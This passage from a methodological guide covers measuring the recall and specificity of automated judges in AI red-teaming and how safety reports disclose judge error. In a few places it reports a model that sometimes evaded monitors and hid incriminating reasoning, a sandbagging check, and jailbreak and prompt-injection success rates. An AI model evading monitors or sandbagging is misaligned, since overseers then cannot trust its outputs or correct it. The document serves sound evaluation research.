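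Small changes to a judge can also affect its accuracy. Three of Mahmud's reviewers became 11 to 16 percentage points more accurate when they had to trace the code's logic and give their reasons before the verdict instead of after it. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms, but a recall figure measured with one output format may still not hold for another. The team should therefore record the judge's exact version and prompt with each recall figure.

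When a team reruns its old planted set on a new version of the judge, it should compare the two versions' verdicts on each output. Suppose the new version misses six failures that the old one caught and catches two that the old one missed. If the two versions were equally good at catching planted failures, a split at least that uneven would happen 29% of the time, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The team needs new planted failures when the target model or attack changes, because the old ones can't show how the judge handles the new outputs.

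Planting failures can change how well human graders perform. Adding 50 failures to 1,000 outputs that contain 10 real ones raises the share of failures from 1% to 5.7%. Given the low-prevalence effect, this increase may make graders more attentive. That would help in the run with planted failures, but the measured recall may then be too high for runs without them. A team that wants to keep using the recall figure should plant failures at a similar rate in every run.

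### Combining planted failures with a random audit

A random sample of unflagged outputs avoids many of these problems, because any failures in it are ones the judge really missed in the current run. However, it requires a lot of reading.

| | Planted failures | Random sample of unflagged outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Failures covered | Kinds the team already knows | Whatever the judge missed in this run |
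| Effort when failures are rare | Unchanged | Grows as failures become rarer |
| Can reveal a new kind of miss | No | Yes, if the reader recognises it |
| Main use | Measuring recall on each known kind | Checking whether that recall holds for real failures |

If one unflagged output in 1,000 is harmful, finding 50 misses would mean reading about 50,000 of these outputs. Planting 50 failures takes far less work and gives a usable confidence interval for recall, but that interval applies only to failures like those planted.

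Reviewing a random sample of unflagged outputs can test whether recall on planted failures holds for real ones. Suppose a judge has a recall of 0.9 on planted failures. It flags 100 of 10,000 outputs, and people confirm that 80 of those are real failures. If the 0.9 holds for real failures, the judge missed about 9. A random sample of 300 of the 9,900 unflagged outputs would then probably contain none of them, and the chance of finding three or more would be only about 0.3%. A team that finds three should stop relying on the 0.9 and look at what the missed outputs have in common. Finding none would be weaker evidence that the 0.9 holds, because even with a true recall of 0.5, a sample of 300 would contain no misses about 9% of the time.

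The planted failures a judge misses can also show which real outputs to read. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), an automated grader caught 91% of the faults that researchers inserted into AI agents' work on clinical tasks, but it accepted all 38 runs in which the inserted fault was a skipped laboratory check. The researchers then applied a rule-based checker to 587 unmodified runs that the grader had accepted. The checker flagged nine in which the agent had correctly placed no order but had never retrieved the laboratory result needed to justify that decision. Reading 60 of the 587 at random would probably have found only one of them.

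A targeted search like this covers only blind spots that planting has already exposed, so the team still needs a random sample to look for others. If the sample turns up a new kind of miss, the team can plant more examples of it and measure recall on them separately.

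## Can a reported rate be corrected for known judge error?

A team that knows its judge's recall and specificity can estimate the true failure rate from the reported one. It can measure recall with planted failures and audits, and specificity with outputs that people have confirmed as harmless.

### Solving for the true rate

The correction starts from the earlier formula for the expected reported rate, r, where α is the true failure rate:

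r = recall × α + (1 − specificity) × (1 − α)

Collecting the terms in α gives r + specificity − 1 = (recall + specificity − 1) × α, so

α = (r + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen on screening tests for disease. The numerator subtracts the false alarms that the judge would raise if every output were harmless. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is the rate at which the judge flags harmful outputs minus the rate at which it flags harmless ones. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags at random, in which case the formula can't be used because it would divide by zero.

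The correction works well when failures are common and the judge is fairly good. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, scanned 31,132 add-ons for AI agents, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent loads when it needs them. Their detector found a security weakness in 26.1% of the add-ons. On 200 add-ons that two researchers had labelled by hand, it caught 52 of 63 vulnerable ones (a recall of 82.5%) and passed 129 of 137 harmless ones (a specificity of 94.2%). The corrected rate is

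(0.261 + 0.942 − 1) / (0.825 + 0.942 − 1) = 0.203 / 0.767 = 26.5%

The correction is small because the errors nearly cancel out. At a true rate of 26.5%, misses lower the reported rate by about 4.6 percentage points and false alarms raise it by about 4.3.

The judge's recall and specificity have to apply to the same unit as the reported rate. If a study counts goals and allows 50 attempts at each, error rates measured on single responses will give the wrong correction, because false alarms accumulate over the attempts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a similar mismatch in their study of the ordering agent. They illustrate the formula with a gate that fails 10% of conversations, and get a true rate between 29% and 56%. But the recall they use, about 0.2, is for recurring patterns of failure rather than conversations, and they had to assume the specificity, so they present the result only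 as an order of magnitude.

### Why low rates are hard to correct

Red teams often report failure rates of 1% or 2%, and at that level a small error in the estimate of the judge's specificity can completely change the corrected rate. Suppose a judge with a recall of 0.6 flags 2% of outputs. The corrected rate is about 3.3% if the judge's specificity is 1, but zero if it is 0.98, because false positives would then account for all the flags.

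| Specificity | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 3.3% |
| 0.995 | 2.5% |
| 0.99 | 1.7% |
| 0.98 | 0% |
| 0.97 | −1.8% |

The correction formula can give a negative failure rate, which is impossible. This happens when the judge flags fewer outputs than expected from its false-alarm rate alone, either by chance or because the specificity figure is wrong for this run.

Few teams know their judge's specificity well enough to tell which row applies to them. If a judge wrongly flags 3 of 200 harmless outputs, its measured specificity is 98.5%, with a 95% interval of about 95.7% to 99.5%. That interval covers every row except the first. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, cites earlier epidemiological work showing that the corrected rate can have a larger average squared error than the raw rate.

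When the judge flags nothing, r is zero and the numerator becomes specificity − 1. The estimate is then zero for a judge that never raises false alarms and negative for any other, whether its recall is 0.95 or 0.05. Zhang and colleagues had this problem with the batch in which the gate failed no conversations and a reviewer confirmed 23 defects. They conclude that a 0% rate from a judge can't bound the true rate without independent human data. The upper bound on a clean result also requires human data, because it divides the bound on the flagged rate by recall, which people have to measure separately.

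When the reported rate is low but above zero, people can avoid the specificity problem by rereading every flagged output and discarding the false alarms. Specificity is then effectively 1, and the formula simplifies to the confirmed rate divided by recall, as in the seeded-bug estimate. With 1,000 outputs and a reported rate of 2%, they would reread only 20.

### What happened in the Covid antibody surveys

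Early in the Covid pandemic, epidemiologists had to estimate the share of people with antibodies to the virus when that share was perhaps 1% and the tests gave false positives at about the same rate. They couldn't easily recheck each positive result, so they used the Rogan–Gladen correction.

Rosin, Cole and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence*, reanalysed a survey of 2,973 people in North Carolina, of whom 24 (0.81%) tested positive. The same test had given false positives on about 1.08% of 277 blood samples from before the pandemic. Correcting for the test's errors gives a share of about −0.3%, which Rosin and colleagues report as 0%, with a 95% interval of 0% to 1.00%. The analysis could not rule out that all 24 positive results were false.

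*Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity and Sensitivity* (Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2020) uses an April 2020 survey in Santa Clara County, California, to compare ways of calculating a confidence interval. In the survey, 50 of 3,330 volunteers (1.5%) tested positive. The test had correctly identified 130 of 157 known positives and 368 of 371 known negatives, which gives a corrected share of 0.85%. If there had been two false positives among the known negatives instead of three, the corrected share would have been 1.2%. With four it would have been 0.5%, and with six it would have been negative.

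The *delta method* turns this sensitivity into an interval. It works out how much the corrected rate would move if the reported rate, recall or specificity moved slightly, and combines the three sampling errors:

variance ≈ [r(1 − r)/n + α² × recall(1 − recall)/m₁ + (1 − α)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/m₀] / J²

Here n is the number of graded items, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of known positives and known negatives used to test the judge. When α is small, the recall term nearly disappears because it is multiplied by α², while the specificity term keeps almost its full size. In the Santa Clara data, the 371 known negatives account for about 83% of the variance and the 3,330 volunteers for 17%, so testing more volunteers would have reduced it very little.

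Another approach, the *bootstrap*, draws new random counts for all three samples using the observed rates and recalculates the corrected rate each time. After thousands of rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For Santa Clara, the bootstrap gave 0.00% to 1.93%, while the delta method, on a scale that keeps the share between 0 and 1, gave 0.20% to 3.50%. Only the bootstrap interval includes zero, and the upper ends differ by a factor of almost two, though Cai and colleagues describe the intervals as similar. They propose a slower method that checks each candidate share against all plausible values of recall and specificity, which gives wider intervals with guaranteed coverage.

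When the true rate is low, the usual confidence intervals can miss it far more often than they should. Rosin and colleagues simulated surveys with a true rate of 1% and a test with recall and specificity of 0.99. With the plain correction, 95% intervals contained the true rate about 90% of the time. In the worst case, with a version that also adjusted for an unrepresentative sample across 80 demographic groups, they contained it only 59% of the time. In that version, 39% of the estimates were cut off at zero and had intervals that were much too narrow.

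Part of the shortfall for the plain correction probably comes from surveys where the specificity test happened to produce no false positives. Each simulated survey used 250 known negatives to estimate specificity. With a true specificity of 0.99, there is an 8% chance that none of the 250 gives a false positive. Both the delta method and the bootstrap then treat specificity as exactly 1, estimate the share at about 2%, and give an interval of roughly 1.5% to 2.5%, which excludes the true share. A red team whose judge raises no false alarms on a small set of harmless outputs could make the same mistake.

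Lee, Zeng and colleagues reduce this risk in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count, so that 250 out of 250 becomes 251 out of 252. They also suggest labelling about ten outputs of each kind first and using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels. In one of their examples, a judge with a recall of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 reports a rate of 30%, and about 200 labels are enough to make the interval narrower than 10 percentage points.

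Such an interval is far too wide for a rate near 1%. Suppose a team's judge has a recall of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.99. To estimate a true rate of 1% to within half a percentage point, the team would need about 4,300 labelled harmless outputs, even if it knew the recall exactly and could grade unlimited outputs.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the judge's average without estimating recall or specificity. People label a random sample of the graded outputs, and the team compares their rate with the judge's rate on the same sample:

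estimate = judge's rate on the other outputs − (judge's rate on the sample − human rate on the sample)

Suppose the judge flags 24% of the unlabelled outputs. On a random sample of 400, it flags 92 (23%) while people mark 112 as harmful (28%). The judge's rate on the sample is 5 points too low, so the team adds 5 points to 24% and estimates 29%. This calculation doesn't divide by J, so a weak judge can't push the estimate to an extreme value.

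A later version, PPI++, also decides how much weight to give the judge:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other outputs − judge's rate on the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. The team picks the λ that gives the smallest variance. In the example, a λ of 0.5 would give 28.5%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with large random samples, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. It also shows that when verdicts are yes or no, no standard estimator beats PPI++ with the best λ. In tests on human votes between pairs of chatbot responses, with 10% of the votes used as labels, the 90% intervals from PPI++ were on average 27 to 30 percentage points wide, compared with 76 to 96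 for Rogan–Gladen.

Weak judges, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, account for much of that gap. They may have added almost no information beyond the human labels. Each test used only 41 to 49 human labels, and the usual formula gives an interval about 25 points wide from those labels alone.

Chen and colleagues simulated true rates between 10% and 90%, so their results don't show how the methods compare at the rates red teams care about. Their variance formulas give a rough comparison at those rates. The table assumes a run of 10,000 outputs with a true failure rate of 1% and a judge with a recall of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.99. The last two rows use the sampling designs from earlier sections.

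| Method | Outputs people read | 95% margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, judge ignored | 1,000 | ±0.62 |
| Rogan–Gladen, random sample | 1,000 | ±1.24 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1,000 | ±0.77 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 1,000 | ±0.55 |
| All flagged outputs and a random sample of the rest | 1,000 | ±0.45 |
| All flagged outputs, divided by recall on 50 planted failures | About 210 | ±0.34 |

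These margins are approximate, because a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about ten failures and the real intervals would be lopsided, but the differences are large enough to matter. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives a margin twice as wide as ignoring the judge does. Plain prediction-powered inference is also less precise than ignoring the judge, because the judge's errors (on about 1.4% of outputs) outnumber the failures. PPI++ is only slightly more precise than ignoring the judge.

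Planting failures gives the narrowest margin of error and requires about a fifth of the reading. However, this margin doesn't account for the risk that the judge catches planted failures more often than real ones, which the random samples avoid.

### Which labelled outputs suit which method

The main argument for the Rogan–Gladen correction is that, unlike prediction-powered inference, it doesn't need the labelled outputs to be a random sample of the run. Lee and colleagues show that it remains unbiased when the share of failures in the labelled set differs from that in the run, as long as the judge's recall and specificity are the same in both.

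Suppose a judge has a recall of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95, and the team planted failures so that they make up half of the labelled set. In the run, 10% of outputs are failures, so the judge flags 12.5%. Rogan–Gladen gives (0.125 − 0.05) / 0.75, which is the correct 10%. On the labelled set, the judge flags 42.5% when the true share is 50%, so prediction-powered inference adds the 7.5-point difference to 12.5% and gives 20%, twice the true rate.

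The two papers don't really conflict, because Chen and colleagues assume a random labelled sample and leave other cases to future work, while Lee and colleagues accept higher variance so that their method works with other samples. A team with planted failures should use Rogan–Gladen or, more simply, reread the flagged outputs and divide the number of confirmed failures by the judge's recall. A team with a random sample should use PPI++, or read all the flagged outputs and a sample of the rest.

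The Rogan–Gladen correction can still give a wrong rate if the judge's verdicts influenced which outputs people labelled. Liu and colleagues included extra flagged add-ons in their validation sample, so flagged ones made up 30% of the sample but 26.1% of the full collection. In the sample, 86.7% of flagged add-ons and 7.9% of unflagged ones were vulnerable. Applying those shares to the full collection gives a rate of 28.4%, about two points above the published correction. This is a rough figure because the sampling also depended on where the add-ons came from and whether they included scripts.

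Their published 95% interval, 23.1% to 30.2%, includes both figures but looks slightly too narrow, because applying the delta method to their counts gives about 21.5% to 31.4%.

### Error rates have to match the model and the attack

Every correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on the labelled outputs as on the outputs used to compute the reported rate. Rosin and colleagues describe how this assumption can fail for antibody tests. If the known positives come from hospital patients, who tend to have had severe disease, the test may detect a larger share of them than of positives in the general population. The measured recall is then too high, which makes the corrected share of positives too low. Measuring a judge's recall on planted failures that are more blatant than real ones likewise makes a red team's corrected failure rate too low.

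A judge's error rates can also differ between target models. Fiedler had two language models judge whether answers to exam questions were right, and measured J separately for answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. These judges assessed correctness, but the same arithmetic applies to judging harm.

| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
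| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Gemma 4 31B judged Qwen's and Gemma's maths answers about equally well, but on biology its J was nearly three times as high for Qwen's answers as for Gemma's. A team that checked the judge only on maths would have missed this difference. In one case, correcting both models' scores with the same error rates reversed their ranking, and the confidence interval excluded the right answer.

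Fiedler shows that if the judge's error rates differ between two models, using the same correction for both produces a bias that grows as J shrinks. In simulations where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction gave a worse comparison than the judge's raw rates. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring J for each model before sharing a correction between them.

Two systems can have the same J and still need different corrections. In the earlier example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the judge reports 46% for one system and 60% for another, although both truly fail half the time. J is 0.6 for both systems, and correcting each with its own error rates gives 50%. Correcting the second with the first system's error rates, including its false-alarm rate of 16%, gives (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.6, or 73%, which widens a spurious gap of 14 points to 23. A team should compare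 recall and specificity separately across systems, since differences in the two can offset each other in J.

The same problem arises between attacks, because judges miss more harm in some styles of response than in others. Suppose people confirm failures on 1% of attempts for both a plain attack and an attack that asks for stories. If recall is 0.9 on the plain responses and 0.5 on the stories, the true rates are about 1.1% and 2.0%. Correcting both with the average recall of 0.7 would give 1.4% for each and hide that the story attack works almost twice as often.

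Correcting the rate separately for each combination of target model and attack takes many confirmed failures. With four models and five attacks, planting 50 failures per combination requires 1,000. A team that can't collect that many could measure recall for a few combinations that it expects to be easy or hard for the judge, and report a range. If recall runs from 0.5 to 0.9, a confirmed rate of 1% implies a true rate between about 1.1% and 2.0%, before allowing for sampling error.

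## What do published safety reports say about their judges?

Readers need the judge's recall and specificity to correct a published failure rate, and usually only the people who ran the tests can supply them. AI developers report their results in a system card or model card, a document released with each new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers many kinds of harm, but its sections on safe completions and jailbreaks don't name the judge or give its accuracy.

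Maple and colleagues disclose much more about the judge in the jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium that develops tests for AI systems. The benchmark's success criterion comes from AILuminate, the consortium's general safety benchmark.

| | GPT-6 Astra (safe-completion and jailbreak sections) | MLCommons jailbreak benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Success criterion | Output "disallowed according to our safety policies", or able to "meaningfully facilitate harmful requests" | Output with the top score for legitimising the harm or for enabling it |
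| Judge and version | Not stated | An "LLM evaluator ensemble" whose component models are secret |
| Recall | Not stated | 83.6% |
| Specificity | Not stated | 62.1% |
| Outputs labelled to test the judge | Not stated | 859 |
| People read outputs the judge passed | Not stated | Yes, in the labelled set |
| Results by category | Yes | Yes, averaged over the tested models |

OpenAI warns readers not to compare scores with those in earlier system cards, partly because its graders change over time. Naming the grader's version would let readers see when the grader has changed. OpenAI also gives 95% intervals for one set of jailbreak results. Such intervals ordinarily cover only sampling error, so they would be just as narrow if the judge missed half of the failures.

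### Working out what is missing

OpenAI reports that robustness to indirect prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads) rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. At the higher figure, the judge flags only 0.21% of attempts as failures, so false alarms cannot exceed 0.21% of attempts. The only important unknown is recall, the share of real failures that the judge flags. The true failure rate is at most 0.42% if recall is 0.5, and at most about 1% if recall is 0.2.

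In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That means half as many failures only if the monitor caught the same share of failures from both models. If it caught 80% of Sol's failures and 40% of Astra's, for example, the two models would have failed equally often. OpenAI's own findings give some reason to doubt that the shares were equal. Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers), and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when researchers pushed it to do so. Other alignment tests also favour Astra, so the improvement is probably real, but the flags alone don't show how large it is.

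Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, which describes a model that is no longer Google's newest, gives some automated safety results only as percentage-point changes. It refers readers to the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) for the evaluation approach. If a judge's error rates stay the same, the reported change equals the true change multiplied by Youden's J. With a J of 0.6, a true five-point improvement is reported as three points. The reported change alone sets no useful upper bound on the failure rate, because a two-point drop could be from 10% to 8% or from 2% to zero.

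xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) does give rates, including a violation rate of 0.30 on AgentHarm and an attack-success rate of 0.33 on AgentDojo. Both are published benchmarks for AI agents, so a reader can look up how they define success. Even so, two developers could use the same benchmark with different judges.

Anthropic has described one of its graders in more detail. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's system card for that model on a check for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded a random sample of 1,000 transcripts. A researcher then followed up on every transcript that scored above zero for sandbagging or at least 3 out of 10 for concerning behaviour. Because the follow-up covered only flagged transcripts, it could not reveal failures the grader had missed.

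### A judge with published error rates

The MLCommons judge marks 16.4% of violating responses as safe and flags 37.9% of safe ones. Maple and colleagues chose it because it had the best balance of errors among the candidates they tested. They tuned it to keep misses low, which tends to raise false alarms, and they say both error rates are still above their target.

The published false-alarm rate can't have held in the benchmark run. At that rate, the judge would have flagged about 38% of responses even if the models had never failed, but it flagged only 11.08% of responses to plain requests and 18.65% of responses to jailbreaks. For the jailbreaks, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a true failure rate of −42%, which is impossible.

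The labelled set may have been harder to grade than the run. Its 859 responses came from 15 requests, ten attacks and 12 models, which allow 1,800 combinations. If the set contained few plain refusals, which most judges recognise easily, its false-alarm rate would be higher than in an ordinary run. Recall would stay the same, because refusals aren't failures. If the measured recall of 83.6% applies to the run, the true failure rate under attack is at most about 22% (18.65% / 0.836) and could be much lower.

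However, the recall figure is less certain than 859 labels might suggest. The labelled responses answer only 15 requests, one or two for each of the benchmark's 11 categories of harm. If responses to the same request have a correlation of 0.1, the survey correction that Kaur uses makes the set worth about 130 independent responses. If Maple and colleagues calculated the judge's error rates from the labels they had used to choose it, the rates are probably somewhat lower than they would be on new responses. The labelled set also omits two of the benchmark's attacks.

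This makes it hard to tell why three of the eight tested models had fewer flagged responses under attack than on plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to follow the altered requests, or that the judge may have failed to decode disguised responses. Measuring the judge's recall separately for each attack would show whether judge error is a plausible cause.

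The judge also influenced which requests entered the benchmark. Maple and colleagues ran candidate requests on 12 models and kept a request only if the judge flagged at least two of the responses. The benchmark may therefore leave out some of the harms that the judge is worst at recognising.

MLCommons grades a model by dividing its rate of flagged responses by that of a fixed reference model. Maple and colleagues intend this to cancel out part of the judge's error. It does so for misses, because a recall of 83.6% for both models lowers both rates by the same proportion, but not for false alarms. For example, if a model fails on 1% of attempts and the reference model fails on 10%, the true ratio is 0.1, which earns a "Very Good". If the judge catches 83.6% of failures but also flags 10% of safe responses, the reported rates are 10.7% and 17.4%. The ratio rises to 0.62 and the grade falls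 to "Good". The top grade, "Excellent", requires a flagged rate of no more than 0.1%, so even a model that never failed would be unlikely to earn it if the judge's false-alarm rate were well above that.

### Two proposals for better reporting

Kaur's preliminary review covers nine public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, dated from 2023 to May 2025. They give exact numbers of both failures and trials for only one yes-or-no harm rate. None of the documents gives the information about dependence between trials that a reader would need to interpret the rate. The review, which Kaur reports in a single sentence, doesn't assess the judges and is too old to describe current practice.

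Kaur uses Anthropic's Claude 2 model card to show why counts need a clear unit. Of 328 prompts, four led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal, a rate of 1.2% per prompt. But Anthropic sampled five responses for each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of these were harmful. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%.

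To prevent such gaps, Kaur proposes a 22-field reporting template for developers to complete for each model and category of harm. The fields include the attack procedure, the unit of counting, exact counts, the number of responses per prompt, the correlation between those responses, and an upper bound on the failure rate. Developers would also report how often the procedure elicits harm from a reference model known to be dangerous and from an acceptable one.

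The template has no field for the judge's identity, recall or specificity. The rate measured on the dangerous reference model partly reflects the judge's recall, but only if the same judge grades both the reference model and the tested one. Suppose a campaign has a 90% chance of eliciting harm from a dangerous model and a 10% chance of eliciting it from an acceptable one. Finding nothing is then 9 times as likely with the acceptable model as with the dangerous one. If the judge misses half of the successes, finding nothing is only about 1.7 times as likely. A developer could measure the 90% and 10% with expert graders, use a weaker automated judge for the real test, and still fill in every field and report a ratio of 9 to 1.

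Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack-success rates can be compared only if they accurately estimate comparable quantities. To define the quantity, a study has to state its success criterion, the range of harmful goals it covers, the conditions of the attack and how it combines repeated attempts. Without these details, readers may be comparing different things, as in a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another.

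Under both proposals, a developer would specify the harm, the attack and the unit of counting. Kaur's template adds exact counts and statistical bounds, while Chouldechova and colleagues require the judge's verdicts to match the criterion. But neither the template nor that general requirement includes a method for finding failures the judge missed, such as planting known failures or reading unflagged outputs.

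### Reasons to withhold information about a judge

Maple and colleagues keep the judge's component models, prompts and decision thresholds secret because developers could otherwise train a model to satisfy the judge without making it safer. They note that nobody can take back a result after publication, so they consider the worst harm each disclosure could realistically cause. Their reasoning is a good case for keeping a benchmark's judge private, and they still publish the judge's overall error rates.

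Publishing a list of the harms a judge misses is riskier when the same classifier also blocks harmful output in a product, because the list would help attackers choose what to try. This is less of a concern for a judge used only for grading, and FAR.AI publishes its leaderboard judge's miss rates by subject.

Withholding results can also make it harder to protect people. MLCommons doesn't publish each model's results by category of harm, partly because it can't yet give margins of error that include the judge's mistakes. Child-safety experts told Maple and colleagues that such results for child sexual exploitation would help organisations that respond to it. MLCommons expects to publish those results in future. For weapons capable of mass harm, it expects to publish at most averages across all the tested models.

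Measuring recall in every category is also expensive because it takes hundreds of confirmed failures. One person labelled most of the 859 responses for the MLCommons judge. A limited budget is a reasonable excuse for a small research group, but less so for a company that relies on the results to release a model.

Some red teaming aims only to find failures so that developers can fix them. OpenAI, for example, retests its models against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. Kaur points out that a reproduced failure shows that a model can produce the harmful output, and no clean result can rule that out. A report that only describes confirmed failures doesn't need to give the judge's recall, but recall matters when a developer draws a conclusion from finding nothing. Anthropic reports that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Claude Fable 5.1. To weigh that statement,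 a reader needs to know how thorough the search was, what counts as critical and how likely the graders were to recognise such a jailbreak.

### Figures that developers could publish safely

A developer could, with little risk, publish its success criterion, the number of attempts and flags, and the judge's overall recall and specificity, even if it also uses the judge to protect a product. It could also say when it last changed the judge and whether it used the judge to train the tested model or steer the attacks.

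For example, a safety report could say that the judge caught 51 of 60 planted failures, including 6 of 10 in its worst category, and wrongly flagged 4 of 400 harmless outputs. It could also say that two people read 300 unflagged outputs and found one failure. Leaving the worst category unnamed would avoid showing an attacker which harm to attempt, but a reader concerned about biological weapons wouldn't know whether the 6 of 10 was for that category.

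An outside assessor could see the full breakdown in private. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes four levels of public disclosure for such reviews: nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, and a detailed report. In a summary, the assessor could confirm that recall was above a stated minimum in every category without revealing where the judge was weakest.
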